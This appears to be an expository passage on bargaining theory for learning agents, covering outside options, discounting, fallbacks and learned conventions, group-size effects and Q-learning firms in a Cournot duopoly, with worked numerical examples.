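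The paper's example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. The total is highest, at $680, when the first vendor has the beach and the second goes to the airport, where it makes only $80. The coco value gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240, so the first pays the second $160 to stay away from the beach. The second vendor doesn't need to commit to its threat of going to the beach, because it would make $20 more there than at the airport anyway.

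Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that all the major solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, coincide when two players have transferable payoffs. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for any number of players that also reflects their ability to threaten one another.

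One axiom behind the coco value is that giving a player an extra action can never lower that player's value. Kalai and Kalai find it natural for an arbiter to reward players for revealing options, since this helps maximise the total. Sabotage adds nothing to the total, yet it raises A's value by 2. Some people object to rewarding it, and in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* Diffractor looks for alternatives that depend less on threats.

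### Outside options

An outside option is a payoff a party can get by leaving the talks for good, as distinct from what it gets while they continue. It can be a mistake to treat this option as a fallback and split the surplus above it equally. If A could leave for a job worth 4 and B has no alternative, this method would give A 7 of the 10 units.

Suppose instead that A and B take turns making offers, are equally patient, get nothing while they disagree and lose very little by waiting one more round. Without the other job, each would get 5. A can threaten to leave unless it gets 7, but B has no reason to believe the threat, because A would get 4 by leaving and 5 by staying, so the job doesn't change what A gets. If the job were worth 6, A would leave rather than accept 5, so B would have to offer 6 and would have no reason to offer more. This is the outside-option principle, which Binmore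 and fellow economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton derived from a model of alternating offers.

| A's alternative | As an outside option | As a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 |
| 6 | 6, 4 | 8, 2 |
| 8 | 8, 2 | 9, 1 |

Which column applies depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. In Binmore and colleagues' example of a strike, the disagreement point d should be what each side receives during the strike. A union's strike fund is therefore part of d, and every increase in it helps the union. A job with another employer is an outside option, which affects the wage only if it pays better than the deal the worker would otherwise get.

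Splitting the surplus above the alternatives makes more sense if a failed negotiation forces the parties to take those alternatives. In the Nash demand game, for example, nobody can make another offer after two incompatible demands. The same is true of talks that an outside event could end at any moment, such as a rival buying the company that one side represents.

Many negotiations involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown, and Binmore and colleagues give a formula for these cases. If outside events end the talks at rate λ and a party discounts the future at rate ρ, a payoff of b after a breakdown counts in that party's disagreement point as λb / (λ + ρ). When λ is three times ρ, a payoff of 4 counts as 3. If A would get 4 after a breakdown, B would get nothing, and they are dividing 10 units with equal discount rates, A would get 6.5 in the agreement, between the 5 and 7 in the table.

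*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory. The outside-option principle performed well against the usual practice of treating the options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution. The principle is less secure in theory, because it can fail when the bargaining procedure changes slightly. In the model above, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked studied a version in which a party can leave after its own offer is refused, as a trader on the telephone might. A can then present an offer as final, and B believes this in some equilibria but not in others.

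Some parties can stop bargaining and force an outcome on the other side. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds this option to the model of alternating offers, with lawsuits, compulsory arbitration and war as examples. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and A could sue B at a cost of 1 unit, with the winner taking all 10. If A has an even chance of winning, suing is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to A. This is less than the 5 A gets from an even split, so the option to sue doesn't change that split. If A's chance is 70 percent, suing is worth 7 − 1 = 6, and B has to offer A at least 6 to prevent the lawsuit.

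In Powell's model, each side knows its own costs but can only estimate the other's. If B thinks a lawsuit would cost A 2 units, B will offer 5, and an A whose real cost is 1 will reject it and go to court. Powell finds that talks never break down this way if both sides expect an imposed settlement to give them what bargaining would have. This condition differs from equal power, which one school of international relations theory expects to keep the peace.

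A similar distinction appears with three or more parties, when some of them could leave together and make their own deal. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive from axioms a solution in which such coalitions set minimum payoffs that an agreement has to respect. Like Nash's solution, it subtracts each individual's disagreement payoff, but it doesn't subtract what a coalition could get.

### Patience and the first offer

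Ariel Rubinstein published the model of alternating offers in 1982. A makes an offer, and B either accepts it or makes a counter-offer one round later. They keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each party has a discount factor, δ1 for A and δ2 for B, which is the value now of one unit received a round later. With a discount factor of 0.95, a delay of one round reduces a payoff's value by 5 percent. If they never agree, neither gets anything.

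Let x be A's share when A makes the offer that B accepts, and y be A's share when B makes the offer. Neither will offer more than it takes to stop the other from waiting a round, so

1 − x = δ2(1 − y) and y = δ1x.

Putting the second equation into the first gives A's share when A moves first:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

If δ1 = 0.95 and δ2 = 0.90, this is 0.10 / 0.145, or about 0.69. A gets 6.9 of the 10 units, and B accepts the first offer because it would gain nothing by waiting. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

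Part of A's advantage comes from moving first. If B made the first offer, A would get 0.95 × 6.9, or about 6.55 units. As the time between offers shrank toward zero, with daily discount rates unchanged, the order would stop mattering and A would get about 6.73 units either way. A's remaining advantage would come from patience. When the discount factors are equal, only the order matters, and its effect fades as both parties become more patient. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the first mover gets two thirds of the pie when both factors are 0.5, 0.526 when they are 0.9 and 0.5025 when they are 0.99.

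These results depend on the form of the delay cost. Suppose each round of delay costs A a flat 0.1 units and B a flat 0.2, instead of a percentage. If A moves first, it gets all 10 units. If the costs are swapped and A still moves first, it gets only 0.1. A small difference in costs determines almost the whole split, which is hard to take as a prediction about real negotiators.

The size of the smallest possible concession matters too. Binmore and colleagues note that if two equally patient parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. A party then loses more by giving up another cent than by waiting a round, so each can hold out for whatever it expects to get. They think real bargainers can usually make concessions small enough to avoid this. Learning agents, however, often choose from a short list of demands.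 By the same reasoning, two agents who can divide 10 units only into whole units could settle on any division once their discount factor is above 0.9.

A reinforcement learner also has a discount factor, which its programmer sets before training. Garrido-Merchán argues that a negotiation result means almost nothing without the discount factor and the order of moves. In self-play, the two agents are normally equally patient, but one may still move first.

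Risk aversion can weaken a party's bargaining position, just as impatience can. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare a model in which the parties dislike delay with one in which they fear that the talks will collapse. In both, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small. A party that dislikes gambling will give up more to avoid a collapse. This is why B got only a third of the pie in the earlier example with square-root utility, although both fallbacks were 0.

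### The weighted Nash solution

Economists often put all the advantages that are not in d into a single number. The weighted Nash solution gives A a weight w between 0 and 1, gives B the rest, and maximises

(A's gain)^w × (B's gain)^(1 − w),

where gains are still measured from the fallbacks. When the parties divide a fixed number of units and each unit is worth the same to them, A gets its fallback plus the fraction w of the surplus. With d = (4, 0) and w = 0.7, the surplus is 6 and A gets 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.2 of the 10 units. With equal weights it would get 7.

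Some economists use "bargaining power" to mean only this weight. Binmore and colleagues show how the weight can come from patience. As the time between offers shrinks, each party's weight becomes proportional to 1 divided by its discount rate, which gives A a weight of 0.673 in the example above. In the pie example, if we count slices instead of utilities, B's risk aversion has the same effect as a weight of 0.667 for A. The weight measures the size of A's advantage but doesn't identify its cause. In other settings, it might reflect A's skill as a negotiator or the size of the group A belongs to.

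A single agreement doesn't show whether an advantage comes from an agent's bargaining weight or from the disagreement point d. A gets 7 of 10 units if d = (4, 0) and the weights are equal, and also if d = (0, 0) and A's weight is 0.7. Telling these cases apart requires changing the problem. If the total rises to 20 and nothing else changes, A gets 12 in the first case and 14 in the second.

An analyst who misplaces the disagreement point d will also get the bargaining weights wrong. Suppose a worker with an outside job worth 4 splits 10 units evenly with an employer, as the outside-option principle predicts. If the analyst treats the job as the worker's fallback, the surplus appears to be 6, of which the worker gets only 1. The worker's estimated weight is then 1/6, which suggests very poor bargaining, although the two sides are equally patient and neither bargained badly.

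### Finding the disagreement point among learning agents

Employers and unions can usually tell when talks have failed, but two learning agents may never hold talks. They repeatedly act and receive rewards, and it can be unclear what would count as the outcome without an agreement. The sabotage game shows how much the choice of this outcome matters.

| Reading of d | Disagreement point | Nash solution |
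|---|---|---|
| Competitive play | (2, 2) | 5, 5 |
| The best threats each can commit to | (1, −3) | 7, 3 |
| The worst each can impose on the other | (2, −3) | 7.5, 2.5 |
| A payoff set by the designer, such as | (4, 2) | 6, 4 |

Competitive payoffs are what the agents get when each pursues its own reward. Here both would work alone and get 2. A researcher can estimate these payoffs by training the agents separately for their own rewards and recording what they get. This works well in a game with one equilibrium, but a game with several, such as the demand game, has no single pair of competitive payoffs.

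The worst payoff an agent can be forced into is easier to define. B can limit A's payoff to 2 by working alone, and A can limit B's to −3 by sabotage. But these two payoffs can't occur together, because A gets only 1 while it sabotages B. Using (2, −3) as the disagreement point therefore wrongly assumes that A can sabotage B without lowering its own payoff.

A's ability to commit to the punishment depends on whether it is still learning. Sabotage brings A less reward than working alone, so a reinforcement learner will tend to give it up unless B's later concessions make up the difference. If A has finished training and its policy is to sabotage after every refusal, it will do so however much reward it loses. The fixed policy gives A the commitment that Schelling's buyer needed a contract to make, and a partner that is still learning has to adapt to it.

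The payoff the designer coded for a failed agreement is the right choice for the disagreement point, d, if failure ends the interaction and pays each agent that amount. It also belongs in d if the agents meet again after a failure, because they receive it while they disagree. If an agent can instead leave its partner permanently and take a solo task, the reward for that task is an outside option and may not affect the division. If the environment also lets A sabotage B between attempts, B's actual fallback is lower than the coded payoff.

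## How unequal fallbacks shape a convention that agents learn

When a group of learning agents can demand 4, 5 or 6, a better fallback affects which of the three payoff-stable divisions the group reaches, because an agent that has one loses less when its demand fails. This happens even if no agent makes a threat or knows what the other side would get without a deal.

Much of the research on unequal fallbacks uses best-response learners. Such an agent remembers what its recent opponents demanded, assumes the next one will behave like them, and makes the demand that would have earned the most against those demands.

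### The cost of a bold demand

Let D be A's fallback. Demanding 4 is safe, because no demand B can make takes the total above 10. If A demands 5, it gets 5 unless B demands 6, in which case the deal fails and A gets D. If B demands 6 with probability h, demanding 5 is worth

5(1 − h) + Dh = 5 − (5 − D)h,

which is more than 4 when h is below 1/(5 − D). With a fallback of 0 the threshold is 0.2, so A should retreat to 4 if it expects more than one opponent in five to demand 6. With a fallback of 3 the threshold is 0.5.

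Demanding 6 succeeds only if B demands 4. It beats the safe demand when the probability that B demands 4 is above (4 − D)/(6 − D), and this threshold falls as D rises.

| A's fallback | 5 beats 4 if B demands 6 less often than | 6 beats 4 if B demands 4 more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

Two agents can therefore learn to make different demands from the same experience. Suppose A has a fallback of 3, B has a fallback of 0, and each remembers ten opponents, of whom five demanded 4, two demanded 5 and three demanded 6. For A, demands of 4, 5 and 6 are worth 4, 4.4 and 4.5 on average, so it demands 6. For B, they are worth 4, 3.5 and 3, so it demands 4. If they keep meeting, A's memory fills with 4s and B's with 6s, which gives A more reason to demand 6 and B more reason to demand 4.

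In the lecture *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor explains that the effect arises because the powerful side gains little from learning to make low demands. With a fallback of 3, A gets only 1 unit more from the safe demand than from a failed deal.

### The same history with two endings

LaCroix and O'Connor work through an example with two players who each remember four rounds. A remembers B demanding 5, 6, 6 and 6, and B remembers A demanding 4 every time. If both fallbacks are 0, A would have earned 16 over those rounds by demanding 4, only 5 by demanding 5, and nothing by demanding 6, so it demands 4. B would have done best by demanding 6, so it demands 6. This adds another 6 to A's memory and another 4 to B's, and the pair stays at 4 and 6 permanently.

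If A's fallback is 4, the three deals that a demand of 5 would have wrecked now pay 4 each. Demanding 5 would have earned A 17 in total, against 16 for either of the other demands, so A demands 5 and the history unfolds differently:

| Round | A remembers | A demands | B remembers | B demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 (tie) | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 5 |
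| 3 | 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5 | 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 5, 4 | 6 (tie) | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 6, 5, 4, 4 | 6 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 6, 5, 6, 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 4 |

The pair ends at 6 and 4, the reverse of the first convention. This result depends partly on chance, because in round 2 all three demands look equally good to A and it picks one at random. If it picks 4 or 5 instead of 6, the pair settles at 5 and 5, and none of the three choices leads back to 4 and 6.

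(LaCroix and O'Connor's own table has B demanding 6 in round 2, because it lists B's total for demanding 5 as 17. The total should be 20. The path above corrects this and ends at the same convention as theirs.)

### From pairs to groups

Conventions usually belong to groups, and an agent may learn how to treat a stranger from how other members of the stranger's group behaved. *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor, 2016) studies this in academic collaborations, such as a professor and a graduate student dividing the work and credit for a joint paper. Its models give one side a higher baseline of success, less to lose if the collaboration goes badly, or better rewards for working alone. In each case, the weaker side can end up at a disadvantage. When every member of one group has the higher fallback, the population is more likely to settle on the convention in which that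 group makes the high demand.

Members of real groups differ in individual power, and LaCroix and O'Connor wanted to explain why people with plenty of it can still do worse in a bargain. One of their examples is that women who earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of the housework. This is hard to explain if each couple's division of housework depends only on that couple's fallbacks.

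LaCroix and O'Connor simulated two groups of equal size, with 10, 20, 40 or 100 agents in total. Agents remember their last 5, 10, 15 or 20 encounters. They can demand 4, 5 or 6 in some simulations, 3, 5 or 7 in others, and 2, 5 or 8 in the rest. LaCroix and O'Connor ran each combination 1,000 times. Each run continued until the groups had settled, which took up to 50 million steps with 100 agents.

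In the simplest version, one agent can have a fallback above 0, and everyone else in both groups has a fallback of 0. When that agent's fallback is also 0, each group is equally likely to get the larger share. As that agent's fallback rises, its whole group becomes more likely to demand 6 and less likely to end up with 4. Members of the other group sometimes meet this agent, learn to demand less, and then demand less of everyone who looks similar. Most of the resulting unequal bargains are between agents with identical fallbacks.

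The effect is especially strong when the powerful agent's fallback reaches 4 or 4.5, since at 4.5 a demand of 4 is never its best choice. But it also appears at much lower values, where the powerful agent would still follow any convention that formed. A single powerful agent has less effect in a large population, though four among 40 have a stronger effect than one among 10.

In another version, fallbacks vary within each group, averaging 3 in one and 2 in the other. The first group still tends to get more, especially when its members' fallbacks and those of the other group vary little. Some of its members get the larger share despite having lower fallbacks than the people they bargain with. Larger populations and longer memories weaken the advantage, partly because large populations settle on equal division more often.

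How agents meet affects whether a powerful agent's fallback also benefits the rest of its group. If LaCroix and O'Connor pair the agents off permanently from the start, only the powerful agents benefit. If everyone mixes for 100 rounds before pairing off, and the powerful agents have a fallback of 4.5, then 90 percent of the powerful agents and 31 percent of their ordinary group-mates end up demanding 6 from their partners. That 31 percent is about twice what LaCroix and O'Connor would expect if nobody had a better fallback. The benefit also spreads when agents keep a separate memory for each partner, as long as they use their general experience when they meet somebody new.

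Equal numbers of powerful members don't guarantee equal treatment either. In one set of runs, each group has four powerful members, but the group whose four take part in twice as many encounters gains the advantage, even though they don't learn any faster. The advantage depends on how often the other side meets a strong bargainer, so a group's average fallback doesn't reliably predict the norm.

### Which convention lasts longest

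In these simulations agents never make mistakes, so the first convention they reach is permanent. If agents occasionally make random demands by mistake, a run of these mistakes by one side can lead the other to change its demands, and the population may then drift to a different convention.

A convention is stochastically stable if, in the long run, the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the rate of mistakes shrinks towards zero. LaCroix and O'Connor report that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1993 that when two populations play the demand game, the only stochastically stable convention is the Nash solution. Young's agents reach it without maximising any product of gains, or even knowing that the other side has a fallback.

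Counting mistakes in the three-demand game gives an idea of why this happens. Suppose everyone in A's group has a fallback of 3 and everyone in B's group has a fallback of 0. The easiest way to dislodge each convention is as follows:

| Convention (A, B) | What dislodges it | Share of mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | B's group demands 5, so A's lowers its demand | more than 1/3 |
| 5, 5 | A's group demands 6, so B's lowers its demand | more than 1/5 |
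| 4, 6 | A's group demands 5, so B's lowers its demand | more than 1/6 |

The convention that favours A's group is the hardest to dislodge. Members of that group lose relatively little when a demand for 6 fails, so it takes many failures to make them settle for 5. If A's group also had a fallback of 0, either unequal convention would be undone if one sixth of the demands for 6 failed, and equal division would last longest.

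For any fallback D in A's group, the figure in the top row is 1/(6 − D), which is larger than 1/5 when D is above 1. The Nash solution has the same tipping point, since the product of gains at 6 and 4, (6 − D) × 4, exceeds the product at 5 and 5, (5 − D) × 5, when D is above 1. Both calculations compare what one side stands to lose with what the other does.

The link to the Nash solution partly holds when agents are cleverer. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998) let some agents anticipate the other side's best reply and respond to it. This helps in some cases, but the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

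How much a better fallback helps an agent can depend on the kind of mistakes agents make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares several possibilities in a related model. If agents deviate at random and all deviations are equally likely, the long-run norm is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If they deviate only deliberately, in the hope of a better deal, it is the Nash solution. If deliberate deviations also become rarer the more payoff an agent would lose by making them, it is the egalitarian solution. A better fallback helps under all three solutions.

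### Unequal norms between equals

Unequal conventions also appear when nobody has a better fallback. The best-known demonstration is *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000). Its agents can demand 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie, and get nothing if a deal fails. Half of the 100 agents carry a dark tag and half a light one. The tags don't affect ability or payoffs, but agents can see them and keep a separate record for each. Each agent remembers 20 encounters and makes one choice in five at random.

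Different starting points led to different societies. In one run, nearly everyone was splitting the pie equally after 150 rounds. In another, after 225 rounds, agents split equally within their own group, but dark agents demanded 70 percent from light ones and usually got it. A third run, after 260 rounds, had the same inequality between the groups and constant disputes among the light agents, who sometimes demanded too much of one another and sometimes too little. Dark agents made high demands because they had learned that light agents would give way, which light agents did because they had learned to expect those demands.

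The equal norm is still the stochastically stable one here, as Young's theorem would suggest for equal fallbacks, but the light agents may remain at a disadvantage for longer than anyone could observe. Axtell and colleagues found that the time a population needs to escape from a bad state grows exponentially with its size and the length of its memory. In the version without tags, ten agents with memories of 13 encounters took more than 100,000 rounds on average to get from persistent disputes to equal division. Escapes from the class system were so rare, even with ten agents of each type, that Axtell and colleagues didn't try to measure how long escape took.

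Inequality results from accidents of history in Axtell's model, whereas Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, derive it from shared expectations in a model of a hiring market. Firms and candidates meet at random and bargain over the surplus from a job, and a coin toss decides who makes the first offer. Either side can leave after a refusal and look for another match. The two types of candidate are equally skilled and differ only in the strategies they play. The market has many subgame-perfect equilibria, and in some of them one type earns far more than the other.

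For example, suppose the two types are equally common, a one-round delay reduces a payoff's value by 10 percent, and an agent that leaves keeps 40 percent of the value of its next match. Kamp and Fish's formulas then allow an equilibrium in which candidates of one type get about 71 percent of the surplus and candidates of the other get about 8 percent. A low-paid candidate could leave, but the next firm would also expect to pay it very little, so leaving is worth about 3 percent of the surplus to that candidate, compared with about 28 percent to a candidate of the favoured type.

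In this market, the wage convention produces the large gap in outside options. An observer who measured that gap might well conclude, mistakenly, that it caused the difference in wages. The same problem could arise in any setting where an agent's outside options depend on how others have learned to treat it.

Kamp and Fish also had agents learn to bargain, using an algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader. It tracks the total each possible strategy would have earned so far and plays the best one, with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. In one example, a two-round game with offers in sixteenths, the firm begins by offering half. A candidate that starts out willing to accept one sixteenth can end up with exactly that, while an otherwise identical candidate that starts out insisting on fifteen sixteenths can end up with fifteen.

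Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, obtained similar results with a version of the algorithm that has a stronger guarantee, namely that in the long run it does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy would have. They proved that two such learners approach an equilibrium when one makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other. Many of the equilibria in their simulations were unequal.

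An unequal norm from a single history is therefore weak evidence of unequal power. Many runs from varied starting points are more informative. If the groups have equal fallbacks and are otherwise matched, each side should come out ahead about equally often, as happened in LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations. If the norms consistently favour one side, something other than chance is needed to explain it, and a better fallback is only one possible explanation.

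### When the smaller group learns faster

Group size also affects how quickly agents learn to deal with another group. If a minority makes up a tenth of a population in which everyone mixes freely, nine in ten of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, but only one in ten of a majority member's encounters is with the minority. Minority members therefore learn how to deal with the other group much sooner than majority members do.

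Learning quickly is often a disadvantage here. When nobody has settled habits and a third of opponents demand 6, an agent with a fallback of 0 does best by demanding 4, since one third is above the threshold of 0.2. Both groups begin learning to demand 4, but the minority learns it first. Once most minority members demand 4, the majority's best reply is to demand 6.

Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, identified this "cultural red king effect", in which a group loses out because of its size, even without prejudice or differences in ability. The name comes from biology, where a species that evolves more slowly sometimes gets the better share of a mutually beneficial relationship. Slow adaptation resembles commitment in Schelling's work. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Similarly, a group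 that is slow to adapt leaves the other group to do the adapting.

In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) found the same pattern in simulations of individual agents, and showed that risk aversion and a preference for one's own group strengthen it. Risk aversion could add to the disadvantage of a poor fallback if people with little to fall back on are also more cautious.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on people. They ran 14 trials with 112 participants in total, divided into groups that differed only in size, who bargained repeatedly for real money. The instructions didn't mention discrimination or inequality, to keep participants from applying their existing ideas about fairness. Minority members earned less on average, and the gap developed as the participants learned to bargain. The difference was statistically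 significant, but Mohseni and colleagues call the results "suggestive", and a convention could form independently only 14 times, once in each trial.

Mohseni and colleagues note that the effect can also go the other way, because some payoffs favour the minority. Amadae and Watts (2023), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found that in models of coercive bargaining the majority gains when conflict is high and the minority gains when it is low. Learning quickly harms a group if it first learns to give way, but helps if it first learns to hold out for more.

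### Learners that see only their own rewards

A best-response learner knows the payoff table, observes its opponents' demands, and can switch completely after one new memory. Many reinforcement learners learn only from the rewards for their own demands, and they usually change in small steps.

The threshold still applies to some reinforcement learners. Under the replicator equation, which approximates Cross learning, demanding 5 becomes more likely relative to demanding 4 whenever its expected payoff is higher. Its expected payoff is again higher when the opponent demands 6 with a probability below 1/(5 − D). The learner responds to this probability through its rewards, without calculating it.

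Suppose A has a fallback of 3, B has a fallback of 0, and both start by demanding 4, 5 and 6 equally often. At first, these demands earn A 4, 4.33 and 4 on average, and earn B 4, 3.33 and 2, so A shifts towards 5 and B towards 4. Once B demands 4 more than twice as often as 5, 6 becomes A's best demand, and under the replicator equation A ends up demanding 6 and B 4. If both fallbacks are 0, the same starting point leads both agents to demand 5.

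Even one failed deal affects the two learners differently. Under the cross-learning rule with a step size of 0.1, suppose A has a fallback of 4 and demands 6 with probability one third. If the demand fails, A still receives its fallback, scaled to a reward of 0.4, which raises its probability of demanding 6 again to about 0.36. B receives nothing, so its probabilities don't change. A's increase depends on the learning rule. Many algorithms compare each reward with what the agent expected, and with those, a failed demand that yields 4 would make A more likely to repeat it only if A had expected less.

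The results on inequality between equals are less certain to carry over to agents that learn from rewards. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, rebuilt Axtell and colleagues' model with such agents. Each agent keeps a score for each demand and favours demands with higher scores. Every round, all the scores fade by 5 percent, and the score of the demand the agent just made rises by whatever it earned. With two tagged groups of 100 agents, the unequal norm was again stable, and more durable than in the original model, where random choices would eventually break it up. But the groups reached it only when one of them started out with a bias towards high demands.

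Weisbuch concludes that learning can reinforce and preserve discrimination that began with something else, such as a war or an invasion, but does not create it on its own. If that held for reward-driven learners in general, an unequal norm among agents with neutral starting points would be better evidence of unequal fallbacks than it is among best-response learners. But Weisbuch's simulations cover only one learning rule, and every agent in them gets nothing when a deal fails.

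## Experiments with reinforcement learners in unequal positions

Weisbuch's model leaves open what reward-driven learners do when one of them has a better fallback. A few research groups have since placed reinforcement learners in unequal positions and recorded how much each one gets. The agent in the better position usually gets more, but the reason is less clear.

Leverage is what a party can withhold from the others or inflict on them, while contribution is what it adds to the joint product. Suppose A and B both have fallbacks of 0 and split 10 units evenly. If A's fallback rises to 4, the Nash solution moves to (7, 3). If A instead becomes more productive and raises the total to 14, with both fallbacks still at 0, the solution moves to (7, 7). A gets 7 either way, but B loses 2 units when A gains leverage and gains 2 when A contributes more.

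An experimenter can test for bargaining power by changing one agent's fallback, keeping what the agents produce together fixed, and training them again. It is hard to change the fallback alone, because an agent that produces more with a partner will often produce more alone too.

### Two firms with unequal costs

The experiment by Martin and colleagues simulates a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price is 91 minus the total quantity, and a firm earns the difference between the price and its unit cost on each unit it sells. Both firms profit from a high price, but each earns more if the other cuts production to raise it.

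Martin and colleagues used seven pairs of unit costs, from 19 and 19 to 1 and 37. If each firm simply makes its best reply to the other, its quantity is

(91 − 2 × own cost + other firm's cost) / 3,

and its profit is the square of that quantity. With costs of 1 and 37, the firms make 42 and 6 units and earn 1,764 and 36. These are their competitive profits.

Each firm learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with a number for every action in every situation. The number estimates the total future reward from taking that action, with a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose a firm's estimate for some quantity is 12,000. It produces that quantity, earns 640, and reaches a situation where its best estimate is also 12,000. The firm then calculates a target of 640 + 0.95 × 12,000 = 12,040 and moves its old estimate 15 percent of the way there, to 12,006.

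A situation is the pair of quantities the firms chose in the previous round. Each firm can choose from 16 quantities, so its table covers 256 situations. The firms begin by choosing almost at random, and the chance of a random choice halves about every 200,000 rounds. Training stops once neither firm's preferred quantity has changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Martin and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of firms for each pair of costs.

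The firms learned to make about 40 units in total, instead of the competitive 48, although nobody instructed them to collude. With equal costs they earned about 1,275 between them, compared with 1,152 under competition and 1,296 for a monopolist.

Martin and colleagues then compared the total profits with several predictions. They calculated some of these from two disagreement points, because the game doesn't specify one. The first is the competitive profits, and the second is the most each firm could earn if its rival flooded the market with 45 units. The figures below are average squared distances from the learned total, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

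| Prediction | Distance |
|---|---|
| Equal relative gains, flooded-market fallbacks | 654 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, competitive fallbacks | 823 |
| Equal relative gains, competitive fallbacks | 4,428 |
| Competition | 7,945 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, flooded-market fallbacks | 40,517 |
| Equal split | 145,750 |

Equal relative gains did best, but these distances concern total profit, so they test the division only indirectly. Total profit still gives some information about the division because the firms can't pay each other, so each efficient division has a different total. Martin and colleagues also plot the two firms' separate profits, which lie close to the predictions of equal relative gains.

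The rules differ most when the costs are 1 and 37. These are the profits each rule would give in that case:

| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,764 | 36 |
| Equal relative gains, competitive fallbacks | 1,866 | 38 |
| Nash solution, competitive fallbacks | 1,818 | 51 |
| Equal relative gains, flooded-market fallbacks | 1,751 | 70 |
| Equal split | 514 | 514 |

A proportional rule raises both firms' profits about 6 percent above the competitive level, a gain of 102 for the low-cost firm and 2 for the high-cost firm. The Nash solution, which Martin and colleagues did not test as a prediction, would give the high-cost firm a gain of 15. The equal split is a poor prediction because it would give the low-cost firm less than a third of what it earns by competing.

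In this most unequal case, the firms learned to earn about 1,800 in total, the same as under competition. Martin and colleagues write that both firms earned significantly more than their competitive profits at every cost gap, but they can't both have done so here if the total was no higher. They also report that the profits were close to efficient throughout. An efficient division of about 1,800 would give the low-cost firm roughly 1,720 and the high-cost firm roughly 80, so the low-cost firm would have done slightly worse than by competing.

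The ranking of the rules also depends on which costs the experimenters change. In a second series, Martin and colleagues kept one firm's cost at 19 and raised only the other's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with competitive fallbacks then predicted total profits best, with an error of 309, compared with 1,626 for equal relative gains with flooded-market fallbacks. The experiment is good evidence that firms with unequal costs don't learn to split profits equally, but weaker evidence for any particular proportional rule.

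### What the firms are paid for

Memory makes the collusion possible. When Martin and colleagues trained firms that could not see the previous round's quantities, profits stayed very close to the competitive level for every pair of costs. A firm without memory can't respond when its rival overproduces, so the rival has no reason to limit its output.

Martin and colleagues also checked whether firms with memory could gain by deviating. They switched one firm to its most profitable reply for a single round, then let both firms follow their learned tables for 40 rounds. In more than 60 percent of runs, neither firm would have gained. The low-cost firm would have gained in around 15 percent. Many of the learned divisions therefore pass this limited test of payoff stability, but a sizeable minority fail it, and a longer deviation might be profitable where a single-round one is not.

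The high-cost firm adds nothing to the joint profit. With costs of 1 and 37, the two firms could earn at most 2,025 together, and they would do so by shutting down the high-cost firm. That firm would then get nothing, since it can't be paid to stay closed. It earns something because its ability to enter the market and push the price down gives it leverage.

The low-cost firm's larger share is harder to classify because its contribution and its fallback improve together. As its cost falls from 19 to 1 and its rival's rises to 37, the highest possible joint profit rises from 1,296 to 2,025 and the low-cost firm's competitive profit rises from 576 to 1,764. The second series comes closer to separating contribution from fallback. In that series, the low-cost firm becomes no more productive and the highest joint profit stays at 1,296, but the firm's competitive profit still rises from 576 to 900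 because its rival has become weaker. Any extra it gets is therefore not a return on its own efficiency. However, the rival has lost productivity as well as leverage, so even this series does not isolate the effect of the fallback.

An earlier experiment with price competition seems to point the other way. Calvano et al. (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning firms set prices instead of quantities. One firm's cost stayed at 1 while the other's fell in steps to 0.25. They divided each firm's profit by its competitive profit. If the firms shared profits in proportion to their competitive profits, this ratio would be the same for both. The ratios were almost identical when costs were equal, but at the widest cost gap the less efficient firm's ratio was 1.44 times the other's.

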